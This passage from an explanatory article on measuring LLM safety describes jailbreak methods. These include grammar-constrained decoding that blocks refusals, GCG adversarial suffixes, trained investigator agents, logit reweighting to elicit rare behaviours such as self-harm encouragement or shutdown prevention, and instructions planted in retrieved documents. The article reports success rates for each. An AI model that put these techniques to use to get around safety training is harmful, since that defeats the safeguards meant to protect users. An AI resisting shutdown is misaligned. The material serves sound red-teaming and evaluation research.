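In June 2026, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* tested this on ten models with an attack named CodeSpear. The attack sends each malicious coding request unchanged and restricts the answer to an ordinary, publicly available Python grammar. The researchers ran five of the models themselves and reached the other five, including GPT-5, through OpenAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI, which both let customers supply a grammar. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* had ruled out OpenAI's service for this technique because it didn't reveal the necessary probabilities. Now that providers apply the grammar on their own machines, a customer can restrict a closed model's tokens without seeing its logits.

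Two of the study's four benchmarks measure attacks. RMCBench supplied 182 malicious requests and MalwareBench supplied 320. The other two benchmarks test ordinary programming ability. An attack succeeded if the model produced code that partly or fully implemented something malicious in the request, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge also scored a stricter measure, the malicious rate, which counts only code that functionally does what was requested. The table gives both rates as percentages, averaged over three runs.

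| Models and requests | ASR, no grammar | ASR, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five locally run models, average | 54.9 | 81.8 | 36.6 | 54.6 |
| Five hosted models, average | 22.0 | 67.4 | 11.0 | 36.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, RMCBench | 20.3 | 85.5 | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5, RMCBench | 32.1 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5, MalwareBench | 31.9 | 50.1 | 4.1 | 19.1 |
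| LLaMA3-8B, MalwareBench | 48.7 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 27.0 |

The attack success rate rose by about 36 percentage points across all ten models. It rose by 26.9 points for the locally run models and 45.4 for the hosted ones, partly because the local models already produced harmful code for more than half the requests without a grammar, which left less room for an increase.

The stricter measure rose by less, about 22 points overall. On the hosted models, a little over half as many answers met it as met the looser one. For LLaMA3-8B on MalwareBench, the judge called more answers harmful, but fewer did what the request asked. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 87% on the looser measure and 85% on the stricter one. Errors at that rate could matter for small differences between models, but hardly for a jump from 20% to 86%.

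The choice of programming language seems to matter little. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, grammars for Python, C++ and Java each raised the success rate from well below 40% to above 70%. On the hosted models, CodeSpear's ordinary Python grammar added 45.4 points to the success rate, compared with 5.7 for an earlier attack that builds a special grammar for each request.

The researchers gave three small models further standard preference training, which favours refusals in words. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut the harmful rate from 28% to 5% when the model could answer freely, but only from 83% to 77% under the grammar. The training had mostly moved probability to refusals, which the grammar then blocked. It carried over better to the other two models. Under the grammar, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 84% to 46% and LLaMA3-8B's from 67% to 47%. Without the grammar, their rates after training were 34% and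 10%. Learning to refuse in words can therefore make a model less inclined to write harmful code, but all three trained models still wrote it more often with the grammar than without it. The paper's defence, CodeShield, trains models to write harmless code when they can't refuse in words.

### Ways to decline inside and outside a grammar

A code grammar rarely removes every way of declining, because a program can do nothing, or do something unrelated to the request, and still be valid. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often wrote programs that did nothing under this restriction, which helps to explain why the attack's success rates against them stayed near 50%. The researchers then changed the grammar to forbid such programs, which is easy to do, and the rate for GPT-5 on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70%.

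A hosting company can also keep refusal available outside the grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a feature that makes answers match a schema, a template for structured data. The model can still refuse an unsafe request, and the refusal comes back in a separate field that the developer's software can detect. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, lists these refusals among the feature's benefits. Refusal therefore has zero probability only where the grammar governs everything the model can return. This is normally the case when someone runs an open-weight model, but for a hosted model it depends on how the company has built the service. A tester needs to check which setup was used before attributing a low rate of harmful answers to the model's training, or a high rate to a lack of it.

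### Masking each step and conditioning on the whole answer

The two-thirds calculation compared whole answers, removing the refusals and keeping the odds between the valid ones. This is called conditioning on a valid answer. A real decoder masks one token at a time and can produce quite different odds.

The difference comes from what the decoder knows at each step. Suppose that the model must choose between token A, with probability 0.9, and token B, with probability 0.1. After A, the model has only a 0.01 chance of going on to write a valid answer. After B, the chance is 0.9. Both tokens can lead to a valid answer, so masking forbids neither and A keeps its 90%. Conditioning also takes into account how often each choice would have worked out:

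$$P(A \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.09$$

Without masking, 9% of the model's valid answers start with A. Masking makes A ten times as common as that, and after A it forces continuations to which the model assigned very low probability.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the missing quantity expected future grammaticality. It is the chance $c(y_{\le t})$ that the model, left to itself, would complete the text so far into a valid answer. The correct probability for the next token is

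$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{valid}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_v P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\;c(y_{<t}, v)}$$

Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever it is above zero, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a valid ending like a certainty.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a harmless request. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Under this constraint, only 30% of the answers ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to complete 00000, which does not end in 1.

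*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact probabilities under the same grammar for an imaginary model that picks each digit at random. The grammar accepts 17 strings, all equally likely for this model, so each should come up one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The same thing could happen to a refusal. Many refusals begin with the word "I", which is also a legal variable name in Python. Suppose the model that refuses with probability 0.97 starts every refusal with "I" and never starts a program that way. A decoder that masks step by step allows "I" 97% of the time, then blocks the rest of the refusal, so the model has to write a program that starts with "I". The share of harmful output is 2% if all those programs are harmless and 99% if they are all harmful. Conditioning gives 67% in both cases, because the model would almost never have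 continued from "I" to a valid program on its own.

A harmful rate measured under masking describes the model together with a particular decoder, so it is not an estimate of how often the model's valid code would be harmful. CodeSpear warns that inference engines and providers implement these constraints in slightly different ways, which can change the success rates. The direction of the bias in its experiments is unknown. Masking can steer a model towards unnatural or degraded text, which might account for some of the code that looked harmful but didn't work, though the study did not test this.

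In principle, the tester can sample from the correct distribution by letting the model answer freely and discarding every invalid answer. For a model that refuses 97% of the time, this means discarding about 32 answers for every one kept, and far more for a model that almost always refuses. Computing $c$ exactly is no easier, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation. *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains models under grammar constraints, calls this generally impractical.

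Several methods approximate it. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts from ordinary masking and lowers its estimate of $c$ each time a sample reaches a dead end. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the algorithm can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once for each grammar to predict $c$ from the state of the parser. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, their method's KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times smaller than masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. A safety tester could use such a correction to find out how much of the rate of harmful output comes from masking.

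### Reweighting while staying close to the model

Overriding or restricting token choice can make a model produce text that it would almost never write otherwise. Reweighting can change the output less, and *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) uses it to search for rare bad behaviour while staying close to what the model might plausibly say in ordinary use.

The method builds on BLOOM, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. A tester gives BLOOM a short description of a behaviour, such as taking sides on a political question or trying to prevent a shutdown. An auditor model invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, holds a conversation with the target model in each, and scores the target from 0 to 10 on how strongly it showed the behaviour. Scores are lower if the auditor told the target to behave that way, since the aim is to find behaviour that the target shows without instruction.

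BLOOM-WILT changes the conversation on both sides. The auditor revises its strategy between rounds in light of earlier scores, which is prompt-based elicitation. On the target's side, a component called LogitTilt computes two sets of next-token probabilities from the same weights. The distribution $P$ comes from the ordinary conversation. The distribution $Q$ comes from the same conversation with an added system prompt and a short prefill that call for the behaviour. LogitTilt draws each token from a combination of the two:

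$$\tilde P(i) \propto P(i)\,Q(i)^{\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the target behaves as usual. As $\beta$ rises, tokens that fit the behaviour gain weight. The method also removes any token whose probability under the ordinary distribution falls below a floor.

Suppose that testers are looking for excessive flattery, and a model is choosing an adjective for a user's poem. It gives "good" a probability of 0.50, "wonderful" 0.49 and "immortal" 0.01. When told to flatter, it gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. With $\beta$ at 1, the combined probabilities are about 0.08, 0.91 and 0.01. "Immortal" stays rare because the model would hardly ever have used it without the instruction to flatter. Among words that the model was about equally likely to use, the reweighting favors the more flattering one.

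The experiments covered four small open-weight models and eight behaviours. With the same compute, BLOOM-WILT elicited more of the behaviour than BLOOM alone in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The most detailed figures are for Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm, over 100 scenarios. The score in the table is the judge's average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns give the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the answers' tokens.

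| Method | Average score | Mean token probability | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, best of several attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.000018 |
| Revised prompts only | 66.2% | 51.4% | 0.0000029 |
| Reweighting only | 99.5% | 54.4% | 0.013 |
| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100.0% | 56.0% | 0.012 |

Reweighting produced most of the effect in this case, and the answers it found were slightly more probable per token than the baseline's. Part of that increase is a side effect of multiplying two distributions, which concentrates probability on the tokens that are likely under both, much as lowering the temperature would. When the researchers raised the temperature to compensate, the mean token probability was almost the same as BLOOM's (51.6% against 51.4%). The score for reweighting fell only to 97.6%, so the gain in behaviour doesn't depend on this concentration.

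A behaviour can still be rare when each of its tokens has a high probability. Suppose the flattering model faces the same choice ten times in one answer. It would pick "wonderful" every time in about 0.08% of its ordinary answers (0.49^10 ≈ 0.0008), and in about 40% under the reweighting. No single word is surprising, but the whole pattern is about 500 times as frequent as in normal use. The 100% in the table is also an average rating under reweighting, not an attack success rate or the share of ordinary conversations that would go wrong.

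The method produces examples of a behaviour in transcripts that the model might plausibly have written. Developers can study these transcripts, use them to train the behaviour away, or test whether a monitoring system catches it. To find out how often the behaviour occurs, a tester still has to sample from the unmodified model or correct for the difference between the modified and unmodified distributions.

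The second distribution can come from different sources. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered large models with the probabilities of much smaller ones.

LogitTilt needs the target's full next-token probabilities, so it suits developers auditing their own models and anyone running an open-weight one. It also needs a model that shows the behaviour when told to. Gemma-4-E4B sometimes refused to encourage self-harm even with the added prompt and prefill. In those cases refusal is also likely under $Q$, so the reweighting can do little to elicit the behaviour. All four targets had only about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and how well the method works on much larger models is not yet known.

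## What do prompt-based tests show?

A prompt-based test changes only the text sent to the model, which is all that most users of a hosted chatbot can change. Nobody can try every possible input, so these tests differ mainly in how they search for a replacement text $x'$ that works.

### Plain requests, rewordings and conversations

In the simplest test, the tester sends the harmful request unchanged, and the result serves as a baseline for other methods. When Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to commercial models in 2023, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0% and Claude 2 with none.

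A tester can also reword the request, disguise it or place it in an invented setting. Small changes sometimes have a large effect. Zou and colleagues' automatic attack failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, but nearly all of them succeeded after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds on each, rewording the readable part of the prompt.

Language models now do much of the prompt-based testing. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), researchers jailbroke a model so that it would help attack others. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4o was 97.5%, which matched expert human testers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, reasoning models received instructions in a system prompt, then planned and carried out attacks without supervision. The overall success rate across all combinations of models was 97.14%, although a pooled figure can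 hide large differences between targets.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls an attack static if nothing the target does can change it, even if a language model wrote it or it includes a fixed follow-up message. An adaptive attack queries the target repeatedly and changes based on the answers.

In a conversation, an adaptive attacker can use each reply to guide the next message. The input $x'$ for the final answer contains the whole preceding exchange, including the model's own replies. Testers can also invent the earlier exchange. Some attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* include fabricated assistant turns in which the model appears to have complied before. This resembles prefilling because the tester writes text as the assistant, but it is still prompt-based elicitation because the fabricated turns are finished messages and the model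 generates every token of the answer under test.

### Searching for an affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues' own attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the request intact and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that a program chooses. The program needs a score to improve. It could aim for one particular harmful answer, but a request has many possible harmful answers, and the one the tester picked might be an unlikely one for that model. The researchers aimed for the opening instead. For each request they wrote a short affirmative opening $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the program looked for an input that minimised

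$$L(x') = -\log P(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x') = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid x', \hat{y}_{<t})$$

GCG is therefore similar to prefilling. Prefilling gives the opening a probability of 1 by inserting it into the answer, while GCG searches for a change to the input that brings that probability close to 1, so that the model generates the opening itself.

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the opening's surprisal, a measure in bits of how unlikely the model was to produce it. The bookshop assistant described earlier would begin to reveal the murderer about once in 1,500 runs, a surprisal of about 10.6 bits. A suffix that cut this to 1 bit would make the assistant open that way half the time.

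The loss covers only the opening of the response. The researchers relied on the model to continue into harmful content, as a tester does with a prefill. They also made the opening restate the request, because a model can begin with "sure" and then do something else. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "sure" a likely first word, but the model would then tell a joke.

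If the two attacks exploit the same weakness, a defence against one should help against the other. Qi and colleagues' extra training against prefills also made GCG suffixes much less successful.

GCG finds a suffix by using the model's gradients to estimate which single-token changes would lower the loss most. It tests a sample of these changes, keeps the best and repeats. This requires the model's weights, but the suffixes can also work on requests and models they weren't optimised on. One suffix optimised on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. Others, optimised on small open-weight models, also worked on some commercial models.

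| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, with an instruction to open affirmatively | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Request, with a suffix (any of several) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

Asking for an affirmative opening achieved little, but searching for an input that produced one achieved much more on the two GPT models. The result in the last row benefited from several attempts. Transfer was also unreliable. Optimising a suffix for longer lowered the loss on the original models but eventually made the suffix less successful on others. These models are long out of date, and researchers dispute how GCG compares with changing a model's sampling settings.

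### Investigators that learn to write prompts

GCG's suffixes often look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect, and each search serves a narrow purpose. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model to write readable prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model. They gave this investigator two tasks: string elicitation, where the target must produce an exact string, and rubric elicitation, where its answer must fit a written description.

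For the first task, the investigator receives a string $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ that maximises $P(y \mid x)$. Because getting an answer to a given prompt is much easier than finding a prompt for a given answer, the researchers collected a large set of prompts and the target's answers, then trained the investigator to produce each prompt from its answer. Next they used DPO to train it to favour whichever of two prompts made the string more likely.

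At this stage the investigator often relied on one strategy, telling the target to repeat the string. Further rounds of training penalised prompts similar to those the investigator had already found. Another way to elicit a harmless string such as "over the lazy dog" is to write the start of the familiar sentence and let the target finish it.

The full training objective also rewards variety and natural language. With suitable weights on these terms, the ideal investigator would draw its prompts from

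$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt as ordinary text, and the second is the probability that the model produces the string when given that prompt. A gibberish suffix can make the second factor very high, but it makes the first low.

The researchers tested 574 harmful strings and 50 harmful requests. For the requests, they again used an affirmative opening as the target string, but during training they added a judge to check that the answers were harmful. The table gives success rates for the best of 25 prompts. They trained the investigator against Llama-3.1 8B, so the other rows show how well its prompts transferred to other models.

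| Target | Exact strings | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o (user prompt) | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The last column reports a check on whether the investigator relied on jailbreaks written by people, which might have been among the real conversations in its initial training data. When those were replaced with purely synthetic conversations, it still jailbroke the Llama models but did worse on the closed ones. The researchers acknowledge that the grader for the harmful requests gave some false positives. Also, when a prompt tells a model to repeat a string, getting that string back shows little more than that the model will copy text when told to.

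In rubric elicitation, one model proposes answers that would fit a given description, and the investigator then finds prompts that lead to such answers. The researchers tried this with 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions and 3,804 of disordered behaviour, based on a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts each, they elicited 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the behaviours. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds of training raised the figure for misconceptions to 93%.

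One description concerned the false belief that red capes anger bulls. The investigator's prompt asked about the visual and auditory cues matadors use, without mentioning the belief, and the target stated it in its response.

The first stage of training alone produced most of the success, with rates of 81.7% and 75.5%. Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct served as both target and judge, so the judge may have shared some of the target's errors.

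### The Safety-Net measure

These experiments show that prompts can defeat safety training, but they don't measure how strongly a particular model resists. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a measure of this resistance in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (EACL 2026). They treat a jailbreak as alignment towards the opposite goal. Safety training raises a reward for safe answers, $R_{\text{safe}}$, while an attacker tries to raise a reward for unsafe ones, $R_{\text{unsafe}}$.

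Their measure, the Safety-Net, compares two imaginary models. One, $\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$, is the best possible model for the unsafe reward. The other, $\pi_{\text{algo}}$, starts as the safety-trained model and then pursues the unsafe reward while staying close to its starting point. For a request $x$, the Safety-Net is the difference in how well they do:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{unsafe}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{algo}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)]$$

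A gap near zero means that an attacker can undo almost all of the safety training. A large gap means that some of it survives. The paper proves an upper limit on the gap:

$$\Delta(x) \le \max_y\,(R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}}) - \min_y\,(R_{\text{unsafe}} - R_{\text{safe}})$$

If the two rewards are the same, the right-hand side is zero and the model has no protection. The more they differ, the larger the gap can be. But an upper limit can only show that a model is weak, and even a high one doesn't guarantee any resistance.

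The experiment sets $R_{\text{safe}} = -R_{\text{unsafe}}$, which makes the limit twice the range of the unsafe reward. The difference between two averages of a reward can never exceed that reward's range, so the theorem rules nothing out here. The case for the measure therefore depends on how well it predicts attacks.

Beetham and colleagues added ten different suffixes to each request and measured the perplexity of an affirmative opening word, which is high when the word is unlikely. A model's score was the difference between the highest and lowest perplexities. Models with higher scores, such as Llama-2-7B, generally resisted three existing attacks better than models with lower scores, such as Falcon-7B. Pythia-7B was an exception because it was easy to attack despite its fairly high score.

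A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. If a model gives the affirmative word a probability between 0.001 and 0.5, depending on the suffix, its perplexity ranges from 2 to 1,000, and its score is the difference, 998. If the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, the score is 8. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on how unlikely the word is with the suffix least favorable to the attacker, so it largely reflects the first words of the answer, as GCG's loss does. A model can also give that word a low probability without being inclined to refuse, which might explain Pythia's result. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

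The suffixes came from LIAR, the paper's own attack, which uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write many continuations of a request. The tester then tries them all. Across six models, LIAR succeeded on an average of 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. If every request had the same 33% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98% of requests, so some requests must be much harder than others. LIAR's judge looked for certain phrases in about the first 30 tokens of each answer, so these figures mostly measure whether the model opened with a refusal.

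### Deployed models in 2026

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four commercial models in July 2026. The researchers gathered 67 attack techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because companies tend to block well-known prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats).

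| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models, but experts mostly exploited the same weak areas as random search. Across the ten pairings of model and area, the rank correlation between expert and random-search success rates was 0.93. A newer version of a model is not always safer in every area. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found at least as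 many in the newer model as in the older one in the other four areas.

The researchers excluded adaptive attacks, so the two zeros don't cover them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks. These successes are compatible with FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5, because an attack can succeed on some requests without coming near 75% of those in a whole area.

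OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes static and adaptive tests of the model without the filters that protect the public product. The static test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak GPT models. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that wasn't used to produce Astra's training data. Astra refused at high rates, and its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often. OpenAI expected this gap because the prompts had been designed to beat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

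The adaptive attackers change strategy during their conversations with the model. For a budget of $n$ attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$, so the pass rate is 1 minus the any-of-K success rate with K = $n$. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. In a separate test of users trying to override higher-priority instructions, OpenAI reports 99.99% robustness for Astra. Attacks hidden in documents fall under retrieval control.

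The results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how much the test setup matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it attacked the deployed service, but the model refused less often than Astra when OpenAI tested it without production safeguards. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, but neither result can replace the other.

### What follows from a success or a failure

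A successful prompt test shows that at least one input leads the model to produce harmful output. The tester fixed none of the answer's tokens, so the model generated the opening as well as the rest. If the test used the public service, a customer with the same access can try the same input.

A successful prompt doesn't establish how often the harm occurs in ordinary use, since users may almost never write anything like it. To estimate such frequencies, the research laboratory Transluce has proposed a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a given description, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The method, which Transluce calls the propensity bound, uses agents that learn to write realistic prompts.

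A failure is much weaker evidence. To show that no harmful input exists, a tester would have to rule out every possible $x'$, and each test tries only a few. If one prompt in 1,000 works, 100 random attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. FAR.AI's result of zero out of 1,000 is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. If those 1,000 were sampled evenly from a space of 100 million combinations, the space could still contain several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks.

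A better search can also succeed where another failed, even when the model is unchanged. Li and colleagues tested two versions of their investigator on the same 50 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One succeeded on 26% and the other on none, so a tester with only the second would have given the model a perfect safety score. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to jailbreak another model acting as an agent. On very difficult tasks unseen in training, the attacking model succeeded 67.0% of the time against a version of Qwen2.5-32B, compared with a baseline of 1.7%. On solved tasks, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Optimised attacks are improving as well. In *Claudini*, AI agents devised one with a success rate of up to 80% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on questions about weapons of mass destruction,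 where existing methods had stayed below 50%.

A failed search is therefore better evidence that an attack is hard to find than that none exists. The difficulty still matters, because an attacker may run out of money or patience, or the company may notice the attempts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, the safety researcher Xander Davies described two years of testing with most of the leading AI companies. He said that universal jailbreaks had become significantly harder to find, but that his team's success rate across frontier models was still 100%.

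## What changes when the tester controls the retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, an assistant searches a source such as a company's manuals or the web before it answers. This gives the model recent or private information without retraining and reduces the number of invented answers.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in their survey of 152 papers, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Before a request arrives, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program called a retriever then converts the request in the same way and selects the $k$ passages whose vectors are closest to it. Some systems instead use BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight.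 The software then puts the passages and the request into a template, often with an instruction to answer from the documents, and passes the result to the model.

Write $R(x)$ for the documents that the retriever selects for request $x$, and $i$ for the instruction. At each step the model supplies

$$P(y_t \mid i, R(x), x, y_{<t}).$$

In retrieval control the tester replaces $R(x)$ with other documents, by editing the collection, changing the retriever or putting documents straight into the context.

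A tester who controls the retrieved documents can leave the user's request unchanged, as in forced decoding, so a filter that checks only the user's message has nothing new to detect. But the documents are still input text, so the model chooses every token of its answer, as it does with a prompt, and can refuse regardless of what they contain. They differ from an ordinary prompt in who can write them. Someone who edits a web page may affect other people's conversations without taking part in them.

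### Three experiments with documents

Testers add documents to a model's context for different reasons, and the results are easy to confuse. The bookshop assistant, which has learned not to give away the endings of detective novels, can again serve as an example.

To test whether the assistant still refuses when the context changes, a tester could ask who the murderer is and add harmless documents about the author's childhood and the history of crime fiction, none of which names the murderer. If the assistant now names the murderer, the name came from its own parameters, and the extra text has weakened its refusal.

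The tester could instead add a plot summary that names the murderer. The assistant might then reveal the ending even of a novel published after its training. Documents that already contain the answer test whether a model will pass on harmful information it is given, but they don't show that the model had that information without them.

In a third experiment, a customer asks about opening hours, and one retrieved page contains an instruction to recommend a particular publisher. The customer's question is harmless, so refusing to answer it would be a mistake. Documents that contain instructions can be used to test whether a model follows those instructions or treats them only as text to read.

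### Eleven models with and without retrieval

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions in 16 risk categories. For each question, BM25 retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia, which was split into about 20 million passages. They used no jailbreaks in this part of the study. They instructed the models to use only their own knowledge when answering without retrieval, and only the retrieved passages when answering with it. Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

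The researchers also checked the documents with two judge models and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They called a set of five passages unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, and its "all questions" column is the average of the two columns to its right, weighted by the shares of safe and unsafe sets.

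| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval, all questions | Retrieval, safe documents | Retrieval, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 9 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 9 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 14 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 13 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 22 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
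| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 37 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 39 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 3 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Zephyr-Beta changed little because it was already very unsafe, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to zero. Gemma-7B's low rate on harmful questions seems to result more from its poor use of documents than from caution. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it misclassified the passages as irrelevant.

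Harmful documents were too rare to explain the increases. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents. Unsafe answers were much more common after unsafe documents, but the last two columns come from different questions, so they don't isolate the documents' effect. Most of the unsafe documents were about malware, one of the categories where Llama-3-8B was least safe even without retrieval.

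An and colleagues read examples of unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on a passage about climate-change denial and how to counter it to write a misleading speech. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too different from the situations in safety training for the model to recognise that it should refuse. Even one document could change a model's behaviour substantially, and more documents tended to make it less safe.

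Llama Guard 2 judged all the study's answers. It agreed with a second judge on 85% of cases, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Judging errors are less likely to explain Llama-3-8B's rise from 0.3% to 9.2%.

### Why prompt attacks failed once retrieval was on

An and colleagues then tried two automatic prompt attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. GCG is the suffix search described earlier, and AutoDAN is a similar search that produces readable suffixes. For each model, the researchers picked 50 harmful questions that it refused both with and without retrieval, and ran each attack five times per question.

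Suffixes optimised without retrieval had high success rates on Llama-3-8B when retrieval was off, but most failed once it was on, however many documents the system supplied. AutoDAN's suffixes transferred slightly better than GCG's, and success rates fell less on Mistral.

This is partly because the search fitted each suffix to a short input, while retrieval surrounds the suffix with other instructions and several paragraphs of text. The suffix also changes which passages are retrieved, because it becomes part of the query. For example, if a gardener asks about pruning roses and adds a string of words that includes "violin", passages about violins may outrank some of the passages about roses.

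To deal with the first problem, the researchers retrieved five documents for the original question $x$, kept them fixed, and searched for a suffix that worked alongside them. If $x'$ is the question with its suffix and $\hat{y}$ the affirmative opening, the search raised

$$P(\hat{y} \mid i, R(x), x'),$$

but in the test the system ran the retriever on the whole input, so success depended on

$$P(\hat{y} \mid i, R(x'), x').$$

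The new suffixes did better than those optimised without retrieval, but worse in testing than in training, because the retriever returned different documents for $x'$ than for $x$. Running the retriever again after every step of the search would remove this mismatch, but An and colleagues warn that the search would be slow and might never converge.

So a tester who reuses jailbreaks found on the plain model could easily conclude that a RAG system is safe, even though it gives more unsafe answers to people who ask without a jailbreak. The 50 questions also exclude every case where retrieval alone overcame the refusal.

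### Do harmless documents always weaken refusal?

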